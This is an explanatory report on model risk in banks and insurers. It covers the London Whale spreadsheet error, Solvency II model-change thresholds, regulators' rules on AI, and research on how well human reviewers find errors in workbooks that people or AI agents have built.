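In 2012 JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default or their credit worsens. The press nicknamed the trader behind the trades the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by US Senate subcommittee staff, and the bank's own task force report both examined a new model of value at risk, the measure of how much a portfolio may lose on a bad day.

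In January 2012 the office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit too. Its analysts thought the existing model was too conservative. The bank hurriedly adopted a new one late that month, without the OCC approval it should have obtained, according to the Senate findings in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013). The analyst who wrote the new model felt rushed and pressured. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* adds that he worked for the traders, not the risk managers, and had never built a value-at-risk model. Someone had to load trading data into the model by hand every day, and some of its components were untested.

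One of its spreadsheets contained a formula error that lowered the value at risk, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports from the bank's own account. The formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, according to Forensic Legibility, a website of case studies. Suppose a rate rises from 2% to 2.2%. Dividing the change by the average of the two gives

0.2 / 2.1 = 9.5%,

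but dividing it by the sum gives

0.2 / 4.2 = 4.8%.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the mistake halved the volatility (a measure of how much prices move) that went into the model.

In a simple model, value at risk is proportional to volatility. For a $10 billion portfolio with a daily volatility of 0.5%, the value at risk at the 99% level is

2.33 × 0.005 × $10 billion ≈ $117 million.

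Halving the volatility reduces the value at risk to about $58 million. If the limit were $100 million, the portfolio would go from well over it to well under it without any trades. JPMorgan's model was more complicated, and more than the formula changed, but the office's measured value at risk also fell by about half when the bank switched models. JPMorgan withdrew the new model in May.

Any of the tiering schemes described so far would put this model in the top tier, because the portfolio contained hundreds of billions of dollars of financial instruments and the bank used the model's output to enforce a risk limit. But a higher tier mainly ensures that somebody senior approves a model. JPMorgan had reviewed and formally approved this one, and the faulty formula still went into use. Finding the error would have required someone to recalculate the spreadsheet, or to run both models on the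 same positions and explain each part of the difference.

A trigger based on the direction of the change, like the one in EU credit rules, would have suited this case better than one based on size alone. The bank could have required a separate team to explain any model change that cut measured risk by more than, say, 15%, especially one that ended a breach. Forensic Legibility makes the related criticism that the bank let the office propose changes to the measure that constrained it. A bank should still be able to replace a model that is too conservative, but it can do so without letting the people over the limit choose the replacement or the deadline.

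A correct model might not have prevented the loss, however. According to the Senate findings, the portfolio breached many risk limits, and the bank largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. An accurate value at risk would have given the managers one more warning, which they might also have ignored.

### What banks have said about approving AI-built models

In 2025 and 2026, banks discussed approving AI mostly in meetings whose summaries do not name the speakers. Their comments were more about AI systems in general than about the workbooks and code those systems write.

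The Bank of England held three meetings in late 2025, one with smaller and UK-focused banks, one with global banks and one with insurers. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants said traditional validation would not be sustainable in its current form as generative and agentic AI spread. Validators traditionally try to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which is not realistic for the most complex AI systems. Participants also questioned whether a person can stay involved in each step once agents do the work. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do.

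Those arguments are convincing for the agent but weaker for the model it builds. A validator can trace every formula in the finished workbook, even though they cannot trace why a language model chose eight years of data over nine. The number of AI-built models is probably the more serious problem. If banks respond by testing only the agent, they may stop examining the workbooks, which are the only part people can still read.

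At an October 2025 meeting held by the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025), heads of model risk from ten banks and building societies discussed how early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how banks classify, record, monitor and validate models. These gaps make any threshold less effective, since a bank cannot apply it to a model that is missing from its inventory.

Commercial pressure may make the gaps harder to close. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a group of public and private experts, said that firms face pressure to show returns on their AI spending, which could shorten development times. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) also record concern about AI that operates with limited human oversight.

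The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, and others published a paper in January 2026 on managing the model risk of generative AI. According to the consultancy iason's summary in *Model Risk Management of GenAI Workflows* (2026), the paper proposes that banks change the inventory to record the components of each AI system separately, including the language model, the standard instructions and the connected tools.

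A bank could apply a cumulative limit to AI-built models more easily if it recorded which components, such as standard instructions, produced each workbook. If validators found that one set of instructions made an agent leave recession years out of its data, the bank could list every workbook built with those instructions and compare the total amount they cover with its Tier 1 cut-off.

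## How insurers set tiers and thresholds

Insurers can sort their models with the same scorecards, matrices and cut-offs as banks, but they often wait much longer to learn whether a model was right. A life insurer that promises a pension to a 60-year-old may still be paying it 35 years later. Over such periods, a small change in an assumption can raise or lower a reserve by tens of millions of dollars. The most detailed European rules therefore apply when an insurer changes the model that sets its capital, and insurers set most of the thresholds themselves.

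### A discount-rate error

Suppose an invented life insurer must pay a group of pensioners $50 million at the end of each year for 30 years. Its reserve is the present value of those payments:

reserve = $50 million × (1 − (1 + r)⁻³⁰) / r

Here r is the discount rate, the return the insurer expects on the bonds that back the payments. An AI agent builds the workbook and sets r to the bonds' yield of 4.5%. The correct rate is 4%, because the agent should have deducted half a percentage point for expected defaults.

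| | Agent's rate (4.5%) | Correct rate (4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | $965 million | $965 million |
| Reserve | $814 million | $865 million |
| Capital (assets minus reserve) | $151 million | $100 million |

The reserve is only 5.8% too low, but the insurer appears to have 50% more capital than it does.

The insurer pays $50 million a year at either rate, so the payments will not reveal the mistake. If it kept only $814 million for these pensioners and earned 4%, the money would run out in the 27th year. In the first year, the only sign would be a shortfall of about $4 million in investment income against the model's prediction, which an ordinary movement in bond prices could hide. A validator who asked where the 4.5% came from could find the error before the insurer made any payments.

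The same half-point error matters more the longer the payments last:

| Years of equal payments | Reserve too low by |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 2.4% |
| 30 | 5.8% |
| 50 | 8.0% |

A cut-off based on the size of the reserve doesn't account for this difference. A $500 million reserve for three years of payments would be about $5 million too low, while one for 30 years of payments would be $29 million too low. An insurer could instead base materiality on how much the reserve changes when an important assumption changes. For the pensioners, it might test a half-point change in the discount rate and one extra year of life for everyone, which would add about $15 million. The insurer should choose which assumptions to test before it sees the agent's workbook, since the agent may have left one out.

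### Major and minor changes under Solvency II

Solvency II is the EU's system of insurance supervision, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU. It sets a solvency capital requirement (SCR) for each insurer, which the PRA describes as the value at risk of the insurer's own funds at the 99.5% confidence level over one year. This means the insurer needs enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Long-term assumptions still matter over a one-year period, because a bad year can include a large rise in the value of payments due decades later.

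An insurer calculates its SCR with a standard formula or, if its supervisor agrees, with an internal model. When the supervisor approves the model, it also approves the insurer's policy for changing it, which must specify which changes are major and which are minor. The Solvency II rule, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires the supervisor's prior approval for major changes and for changes to the policy itself. Minor changes don't need approval if the insurer follows the policy. Under a 2015 European Commission regulation, a combination of minor changes needs approval if it counts as a major change.

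EU law fixes the percentages at which a bank must seek permission to change its credit model. Under Solvency II, the insurer proposes its own threshold and the supervisor decides whether to accept it. This lets a pension insurer and a storm insurer watch for different things, but makes their thresholds hard to compare.

The PRA's *Changes to an Internal Model or Internal Model Change Policy* allows UK insurers to change their internal models only in line with their approved policies. The rule is the same whether an actuary or an agent rewrites a formula. An agent asked to tidy up a spreadsheet can therefore make a regulated change, and the insurer has to be able to tell when this happens.

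The policy may need to cover workbooks outside the capital model. For example, the PRA says a change to a model of technical provisions (the Solvency II term for reserves) may be within scope if it affects the SCR. The pensioners' workbook would probably be in scope. An insurer can exclude something from the policy, but it is good practice to justify the exclusion.

### What counts as a major change

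According to the PRA, most UK insurers define a major change as one that changes their total SCR by a certain percentage. Neither the PRA nor the Solvency II rule on change policies sets that percentage. The PRA expects each insurer to justify the percentage it chooses, and suggests showing which past changes would have counted as major.

The PRA considers it better to add triggers for individual risks, and the arithmetic of diversification shows why. Insurers rarely suffer their worst losses on every risk in the same year, so the total SCR is less than the sum of its parts. For two unrelated risks, a common formula is

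total = √(longevity² + market²).

Longevity risk is the danger that customers live longer than expected. Suppose a British insurer needs £56 million for longevity risk and £192 million for market risk. The total is £200 million. An agent then revises the longevity model and halves its requirement to £28 million, which gives a new total of

√(28² + 192²) = £194 million.

The total has fallen by only 3%. If the insurer's policy had a 10% trigger (an illustrative figure), the insurer would class the change as minor, although the capital for longevity risk has halved. A second trigger of, say, 20% on the requirement for any single risk would make the change major. The PRA also encourages insurers to consider special thresholds for parts of the model that are highly material, depend heavily on judgement or have known limitations.

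Some changes should be major whatever their effect on the SCR. The PRA's examples include a fundamental change of method and a change to a key expert judgement about a risk. An insurer can also treat a change as major if it needs sign-off above a certain level of seniority.

Under *Expectations for meeting the PRA's internal model requirements for insurers under Solvency II*, a PRA supervisory statement (2024), insurers should also treat adding a new risk to the model as a major change. An insurer may be able to treat the addition as minor if the change only splits or combines risks the model already covers, or adds a risk within an existing sub-module. The effect must stay below the insurer's threshold for a major change, and the insurer must record its reasons.

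As with bank credit models, these triggers can catch changes whose effect appears only later. For example, an agent asked to speed up a model might replace a full simulation with an approximation that gives nearly the same SCR until a market crash. Someone still has to read the code closely enough to notice that the method has changed.

### Adding minor changes together

Insurers sometimes struggle to define when several minor changes amount to a major one. The PRA says the better policies specify how to add the changes, over what period, and what total counts as major. As a starting point, it suggests adding the changes' absolute values, ignoring whether each one raises or lowers the SCR.

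Suppose the insurer with the £200 million SCR has a 10% threshold, or £20 million, and makes four changes in a year. For simplicity, each effect is a percentage of the original SCR.

| Change | Effect on SCR | Net total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New death rates | +£12 million | +£12 million | £12 million |
| New bond data | −£14 million | −£2 million | £26 million |
| Different expense forecast | +£10 million | +£8 million | £36 million |
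| Faster simulation | −£12 million | −£4 million | £48 million |

The SCR ends the year only 2% lower, and the net total never comes near the threshold, but the absolute total crosses it at the second change. The absolute total is the safer measure because the small net effect depends on all four changes being right. If the new death rates are correct but the new bond data are wrong, the insurer's SCR is £14 million too low. The PRA allows an insurer to offset two changes if it can show why that is reasonable, such as when one change corrects the other.

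Using absolute values also catches changes that the EU's rule for banks would miss, since that rule covers only falls in risk-weighted assets. But an insurer that makes many harmless corrections will reach its threshold sooner, and AI agents make corrections easy. The insurer may then have to choose between delaying useful fixes and applying for approval of a group of individually trivial changes.

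The running total resets to zero at the end of an annual cycle or when the PRA receives a major change application that it later approves. Changes on either side of a reset are therefore not added together. A 9% change in December and another 9% in January would total 18%, but neither year's total would reach 10%. In its statement *Solvency II: Changes to internal models used by UK insurance firms*, the PRA encourages insurers to discuss the accumulated changes before resetting the total. An insurer could also keep a separate rolling 12-month total.

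### Approval and reporting in the UK

| | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|
| Internal sign-off | Executive managers approve it; the board signs off the application | Executive managers at least know about it, where appropriate |
| PRA approval | Before the insurer uses it for its official SCR | None |
| Evidence | Reasons, description, results, independent validation and a log of past and planned changes | Reasons, in the model's records |
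| Report to the PRA | Application and quarterly summary | Quarterly summary |

The rows on applications and their evidence come from the 2018 version of the PRA's statement, which the PRA updated in 2024. In that version, the PRA expects an insurer to apply no more than once a year in normal circumstances, though one application can cover several changes. Until the PRA approves a change, the insurer keeps using its existing approved model. An agent may finish a new longevity model in an afternoon, but the insurer could wait many months before using it to set capital. This delay gives people a reason to design changes that stay below the threshold.

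The PRA has some protection against this. It reviews the quarterly reports and can challenge a change that it thinks the insurer should have classed as major. It also expects an insurer that wants new thresholds to back-test them by applying them to past changes and seeing how the classifications would have differed. If a new threshold would have turned five of the last six major changes into minor ones, the insurer would have to justify the new threshold.

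Once a year, insurers must also explain to the PRA why their SCR has changed since the previous year-end. If the SCR fell by £30 million and the insurer can trace £10 million to sales of shares and £12 million to model changes, it has £8 million left to explain. An unexplained remainder is one of the few early signs of an error in a long-term model. But it would not reveal a wrong discount rate for the pensioners if the agent had used that rate in both years.

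The PRA expects an insurer's documentation to justify all relevant assumptions and to let an independent, knowledgeable person understand the model. The insurer should also be able to reproduce the results from the documents and inputs. The numbers in a finished AI-built workbook are usually easy to reproduce, but the reasons for its assumptions may be missing. An explanation the agent gives later, when asked, is not good evidence of why it chose an assumption.

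Finally, a senior manager, usually the chief risk officer, should attest in writing every year that the model meets the requirements, or that the insurer has a credible plan to fix any failings found in validation. One named person therefore attests to the whole model, including any parts an agent wrote.

### Europe's plan to shorten its guidelines

EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, has guidelines that explain the Solvency II rules in more detail, and the PRA still refers British insurers to those on internal models. In April 2026, EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening 13 sets of guidelines to reduce the administrative burden. It would delete about 83 of the 294 guidelines, including some on internal models, and apply the revised set from 30 January 2027, according to the Actuarial Association of Europe's *Consultation Summary Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (2026).

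EIOPA proposes shortening its Solvency II guidelines partly because supervisors already follow some of them as a matter of course. The association, which represents the actuarial profession, responds in *Public consultation on the proposal for shortening EIOPA Guidelines under Solvency II* (2026) that supervisors may do so because the guidelines exist. It wants to keep a guideline on proportionality in how supervisors examine internal models, so that insurers can still argue for a lighter examination. It also wants to keep one that makes supervisors raise substantial concerns early in the approval process, before an insurer has spent heavily on a model.

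The association has a good argument about early warnings, but AI agents weaken it slightly. If development becomes cheap, an insurer loses less when a supervisor rejects a model late. It still loses the time its validators and managers spent on the model, which agents have reduced much less.

### Relying on a model someone else built

Actuaries also have professional standards, which apply to the person doing the work. The main U.S. standard for this purpose is Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56, *Modeling*, which the Actuarial Standards Board adopted in 2019. Under it, an actuary who relies on a model that others developed, and who has limited ability to get information about it or understand how it works, should disclose the extent of that reliance. The actuary should also make a reasonable attempt to gain a basic understanding of the model's original purpose, general operation, main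 sensitivities, and strengths and limitations.

The board wrote the reliance provision with vendors and colleagues in mind. Its wording doesn't quite fit an AI-built workbook, because the actuary can open every formula but has no developer to question. On a careful reading, an actuary who can inspect a workbook should do so, and not use the provision to avoid the work. Even a basic understanding of the main sensitivities of the pensioners' reserve would lead the actuary to the discount rate.

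The British equivalent is the Financial Reporting Council's Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100), whose current version took effect in July 2023. It requires the models that actuaries use in technical work to be fit for purpose, with enough controls and testing for users to rely on the results. Because the requirement covers the use of a model, it applies whether the model came from a colleague, a vendor or an AI agent.

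Neither standard sets a monetary threshold below which an actuary can skip these steps. Both allow the amount of testing to vary with the amount at stake. That gives actuaries flexibility but little protection from a manager who wants a quick result. An insurer can help by setting a minimum in its own tiering policy, such as requiring an actuary to independently derive the discount rate for any reserve above $100 million.

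### Money and policyholders in the rules on AI

Insurance supervisors have also issued documents on AI itself. These are more relevant to an insurer's use of an agent than to a finished workbook with no AI in it. They differ on whether to count harm to the insurer's finances as well as harm to its customers.

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (August 2025) explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. (The Act's high-risk class includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.) Under the Opinion, insurers should first assess the risk of each use of AI, including the number of customers it affects, the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy and the danger of discrimination. They should also consider how important the use is to their own finances and operations.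 An agent that builds the pensioners' reserve would rate low on most of the customer factors but high on the financial ones.

In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' coordinating body, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. It takes effect only in states that issue it. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for managing AI, with controls that reflect factors including the potential harm to consumers and how much people take part in the final decision. How strict the controls are therefore depends mainly on effects on policyholders. The reserving agent makes no decisions about individual customers, so an insurer that followed only the bulletin could give it light controls, even though a reserve that is $50 million too low might eventually leave thousands of pensioners unpaid.

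The NAIC's AI evaluation tool, a set of questions for regulators to put to insurers, comes closer to covering this case. The draft that the NAIC circulated in 2025 includes questions about how many of an insurer's AI systems affect consumers and how many have a material financial impact. An insurer needs its own definition of "material" before it can answer the second question.

Quebec's financial regulator, the AMF, published a draft guideline on AI in 2025. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions imposes risk management requirements* (2025) describes the AMF's approach as consistent with OSFI's and based on a risk rating and controls throughout a system's life. The draft also includes expectations on the fair treatment of clients, so it covers risks to policyholders as well as to the institution, and neither kind of risk depends on a fixed amount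 of money.

### What changes for Canadian insurers

The 2017 version of Guideline E-23 covered only deposit-taking institutions, such as banks and trust companies. The new version covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including life insurers and property and casualty insurers. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that this includes the Canadian branches of foreign insurers. The guideline excludes federally regulated pension plans because they have a separate supervisory framework. OSFI's *Backgrounder* confirms that the guideline covers traditional actuarial models as well as AI.

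From May 2027, a Canadian insurer will need to inventory its reserving, pricing and capital models and rate their risk, using a method that counts both money and effects on customers. Some institutions told OSFI that validating all of their hundreds of models would be onerous. OSFI declined to set a frequency for reviews and said the risk rating should determine it. An insurer can therefore validate the model for its pensioners' reserve every year and a model that forecasts office costs only rarely.

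In its answers to the consultation, OSFI agreed that the automated processes an institution uses to build models should receive independent review in proportion to their risk. OSFI did not name AI agents, but an agent that writes reserving workbooks is clearly such a process. A Canadian insurer should therefore expect to review the agent's instructions and tools as well as each important workbook.

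OSFI also refused to exempt models that produce a single result or run only occasionally. It warned that a model outside a production environment, the controlled system where an institution runs its regular software, may deserve a higher rating than expected because it lacks that system's controls. Many AI-built workbooks run outside such an environment. If an actuary has an agent value a block of pensions for a possible sale, the workbook may exist only on the actuary's laptop, with no access limits or record of edits, and the insurer may use the result to agree on a price it cannot change later.

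OSFI expects a subsidiary or branch to assign its own rating to a model supplied by its parent company, because the parent's rating may not reflect the local risk. A workbook that a large foreign group puts in its lowest tier could therefore belong in the highest tier at its small Canadian branch.

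## What counts as human review and how well it works

Tiers and thresholds determine which models a person must review, but banks use "review" for several activities, from glancing at a total to shutting down an agent. If a policy doesn't specify which one it requires, staff can choose the easiest.

### Five kinds of review

The table separates five activities, using errors that could occur in the invented bank's $400 million credit loss workbook.

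| Kind of review | What the person does | Error this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the output | Judges whether the result looks plausible | A misplaced decimal point that cuts the reserve from $8 million to $0.8 million |
| Testing the model | Changes inputs and watches the result | A formula that skips the loans added last month |
| Independent validation | Examines the data, method and working of a model someone else built | A table of losses that stops before the last recession |
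| Approval before use | Decides whether anyone may rely on the model | None directly, but the approver can refuse a model that nobody has validated |
| Supervision during use | Watches a running system and can stop it | A faulty monthly update that an agent is about to post to the ledger |

Reading the output is the quickest form of review and the least reliable. A manager would probably question a reserve of $0.8 million if last quarter's was $7.9 million, but would accept $8 million when the right figure is $8.8 million. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, calls this "eyeballing" and considers it a good way to begin, but he found no evidence that it substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones.

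Testing can expose errors in the formulas. At the 2% loss rate, adding a $10 million loan to the workbook should raise the reserve by $200,000. If the reserve doesn't change, a formula is leaving out new loans. The tester can catch this error because they can calculate the right answer separately, but no such test shows whether the 2% rate itself is right. Panko calls the lack of a separate source for the correct result the oracle problem, and thinks it is the most serious obstacle to testing spreadsheets because most of them have no such source. People also tend to choose inputs that confirm their model works.

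The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies treat testing as part of a model's development, so the developer can do it with the users. Validation includes assessing the model's design, comparing its results with what happened, and continuing to monitor it. A newly built credit loss workbook has no outcomes to compare yet, so the validator has to rely mostly on the design and the data.

Approval before use is often called "human in the loop", and supervision during use is often called "human on the loop". A finished workbook doesn't act by itself, so the second term mostly applies to agents. If an agent re-estimates the loss rate every month and posts the new reserve, a supervisor can stop a bad update only if the agent waits long enough for someone to see it.

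### Effective challenge

The US agencies call good review "effective challenge". It requires reviewers with expertise, independence and standing, and it applies from a model's development through its monitoring, so a single meeting before launch is not enough.

Reviewers need to know the subject a model covers. Someone who knows Excel well can find a broken formula in the credit loss workbook but may not know that eight years of loss data with no recession are too few.

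The agencies do not require a separate validation department for independence. In their view, the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on organisational structure, but they warn about conflicts of interest between reporting lines, such as those of developers and validators. If an analyst asks an agent to check a workbook that the agent has just written, the check is not an independent review. A second AI system may be more independent, but it has no authority to require corrections.

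A validator's standing is easiest to judge when a correction costs money. Suppose a validator at the invented bank concludes that the loss rate should be 2.2%, which would reduce the quarter's profit by $0.8 million. The finance director wants to publish on Friday. If the validator can neither delay the figure nor take the dispute to someone who can, the review is advice rather than effective challenge.

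The agencies allow banks to use a model before validating it when the need is urgent. This could apply if the bank buys a loan portfolio on Monday and needs a reserve by Friday. The bank could use an unvalidated AI-built workbook for a provisional figure but forbid its use for pricing new loans. The guidance sets no deadline for completing validation, so the bank has to set its own. Otherwise unvalidated use could become routine, because an agent can produce urgent models much faster than validators can examine them.

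### The OCC's conditions for meaningful oversight

The OCC's November framework for examiners covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI agents. According to Morrison Foerster, a person on the loop needs the authority and practical ability to intervene. A bank may decide how much of either kind of oversight it needs based partly on how many actions an agent takes. It may also consider the agent's autonomy and the consequences and reversibility of its actions, which also affect the tier.

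According to National Law Review's summary of the OCC's framework, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt what the system does. It also reports the OCC's warning that approval amounting to little more than clicking a button may not provide meaningful oversight. Large numbers of approvals, or too little time to intervene, may also undermine oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) likewise concludes that merely designating a reviewer may not be enough for banks.

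Two of the OCC's four conditions, expertise and authority, closely match the tests of effective challenge. The other two, information and capacity, are additions that matter for AI-built models. An approver who receives a workbook without the agent's instructions lacks information, and one who receives 80 workbooks in an afternoon lacks capacity. The framework covers independent challenge elsewhere, but independence is not one of the four conditions. The analyst who requested a workbook could therefore meet all four without being independent enough to approve it.

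A bank can check its own records for nominal approval. If one model in five has a consequential error and reviewers find 60% of these errors, as in the break-even example, an approver should send back about 48 of every 400 models. An approver who has passed 400 in a row either receives unusually good models or isn't examining them.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers (the developers of high-risk AI systems) to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit each system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build the measures into the system or specify them for deployers (the organisations that use it). The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of these requirements as amended in July 2026.

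The people assigned to oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure

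The list includes both approval and supervision. The Act requires two people to separately confirm certain identifications only for remote biometric systems, such as facial recognition, so a bank can meet Article 14 with one reviewer.

Two high-risk uses matter most to banks and insurers. One is assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies), as Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, confirms. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The duties for these uses were due to apply from August 2026. The amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

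The EU AI Act classifies systems as high-risk by their intended purpose, with no monetary threshold. It covers an AI system that scores people for €500 loans but not one that estimates losses on a €5 billion portfolio of corporate loans, although an error in the second could cost the bank far more. Article 14 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, while other laws deal with bank solvency. A bank that used the Act's list as its materiality policy would therefore leave the models with the most money at stake without review.

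It is also unclear whether the Act covers AI-built models, because it regulates AI systems and a workbook of fixed formulas is probably not one. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, which ordinary spreadsheet formulas don't do. A recital also excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons", though that doesn't quite describe rules that an agent wrote. The case for applying Article 14 is much stronger if the agent itself scores the applicants.

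*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act's duty on awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that its focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a bank could warn every reviewer about over-reliance but still encourage it by allowing them only three minutes per model.

The duty is also hard to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on how effective the oversight is. A checklist can confirm that the bank has named a reviewer and installed a stop button. The bank could test whether the reviewer finds errors by planting some in a workbook and counting how many the reviewer reports.

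### What US examiners were asking in 2026

In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, particularly in lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening. CNA reported that the questions covered human oversight, "kill switches" for shutting systems down, and who has authority to intervene.

By October, all three agencies were asking more specific questions. Besides asking whether people remain involved in key decisions, examiners asked how banks approve agents' actions, what prevents agents from exceeding their authority, and how a bank can shut down an autonomous system. Khaleej Times reported that the inquiries went to large, mid-size and smaller banks, and that regulators were still gathering information, not yet prescribing what lenders should do.

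Most of these questions are about whether a person can intervene, and none of those reported is about how many errors a bank's reviewers find.

### How many spreadsheet errors people find

In the 1990s, Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii measured how well people find errors in spreadsheets. He planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 information systems undergraduates inspect it, first alone and then again in 20 groups of three (Panko 1999, *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*). He took steps to prevent hasty work.

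Individuals found 63% of the errors on average, or about five of the eight. Groups found 83%, or between six and seven. If three people each had an independent 63% chance of finding any given error, at least one of them would find

1 − 0.37³ = 95%.

The groups did noticeably worse than that, probably because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Even so, Panko points out that the groups' advantage came from the errors individuals had the most trouble finding.

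The discussion itself may have added little. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008), students each inspected a spreadsheet alone, and the researchers then combined the results of every possible set of three. On average, a set found 81% of the errors. A bank could therefore get most of the benefit of group review by having three reviewers work separately and merging their lists.

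Using three reviewers costs at least three times as much, which makes sense only for large models. In the earlier break-even example, a review costs $6,000, one model in five has a consequential error and the error costs 0.2% of the amount covered. Two more reviewers cost $12,000 and raise the detection rate by 20 percentage points, so they pay for themselves above

$12,000 / (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.002) = $150 million.

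On these figures, the $400 million credit loss workbook justifies a team and a $50 million one does not.

Other experiments gave individual detection rates close to Panko's. He reports 56% for a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, while *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) gives 51% and 66% for two studies by the same group. In the 1993 study, accountants did slightly better than business students, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more errors than inexperienced ones. This suggests that spreadsheet experience is a poor qualification for a reviewer.

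Detection rates have been lower for software than for workbooks. In one experiment Panko cites, individuals found 23% of the planted errors in a program, and teams of three found 44%. AI-built models written in code may therefore be harder to review than workbooks, although the programs and errors differed too much for a direct comparison.

The spreadsheet experiments mostly used students and small spreadsheets with planted errors. A bank's validators know more about credit losses, which should help them question a loss rate. But Panko's students were there to look for errors and he kept them from rushing, conditions that many office reviewers don't have. A detection rate of about 60% is a reasonable assumption for a careful individual, but too high for someone who only skims the workbook before approving it.

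### Checking an AI system's work

The AI system that built a model may persuade reviewers before they start checking it, which makes their review more difficult. The experiments below tested people on diagnoses, business cases and labels, not on financial workbooks.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All had taken a course in using AI that covered how to evaluate its output, and they were free to use or ignore a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, so neither their training nor their freedom to ignore the suggestions fully protected them. The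 study was small, and the doctors given faulty suggestions saw errors in half their cases, far more often than most reviewers would.

An earlier experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023), used a task closer to financial analysis. Management consultants had to recommend a strategy for a company, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The task was designed so that the AI system of the time would tend to get it wrong. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84% reached the right answer, and those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to do so. Current systems might well solve that case, but the same risk would then arise in harder cases, where a wrong answer is more difficult for a person to recognise.

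*Bias in the Loop* (Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-generated labels. Those who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Payment for good performance had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured it. To help keep reviewers engaged, a bank could let them report a suspicious formula and leave the repair to the developer.

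Working with AI may also leave people less able to review. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, against 67% for those who did not, and the gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. An analyst who has had an agent write a workbook may therefore be worse at checking it than one who wrote the formulas by hand.

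Human review may become less effective as AI systems make fewer errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for targets, much as airport staff search luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of financial models behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. The total number of missed errors could still fall, but by less than the reviewers' earlier detection rate would suggest.

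### Review time when models multiply

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) recommends limiting an individual inspection to about an hour at a time and about 100 lines of code an hour, because people find fewer errors when they go faster or continue for longer. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) allows two hours at the same speed.

Reviewers who hurry can miss many more faults. *Sarbanes-Oxley* cites a software study in which inspectors sped up from 50 to 200 lines an hour and the rate of faults they detected fell from 1.6% to 0.6%. If those rates are shares of the lines inspected, the inspectors found 0.8 faults an hour at the slower speed and 1.2 at the faster one. A manager who counted only faults found per hour would prefer the faster speed, even though it left more faults in every program. Speed may not be the whole cause, since inspectors may go faster through code with fewer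 faults.

Suppose a reviewer at the invented bank has 1,500 hours a year. Each workbook has 1,500 different formulas and, as in Panko's experiment, eight errors spread evenly among them. The reviewer reads 100 formulas an hour, treating a formula like a line of code, and finds 63% of the errors in the part they read.

| Models a year | Hours per model | Share of formulas read | Errors found per model | Errors left in all models |
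|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 100% | 5 | 300 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 50% | 2.5 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 3 | 20% | 1 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 10% | 0.5 | 7,500 |

In every row, the reviewer finds about 500 errors a year, because the number of formulas they can read does not change. All the additional errors stay in the models. To check every formula in 1,000 workbooks, the reviewer would have to read 1,000 formulas an hour, ten times the recommended limit.

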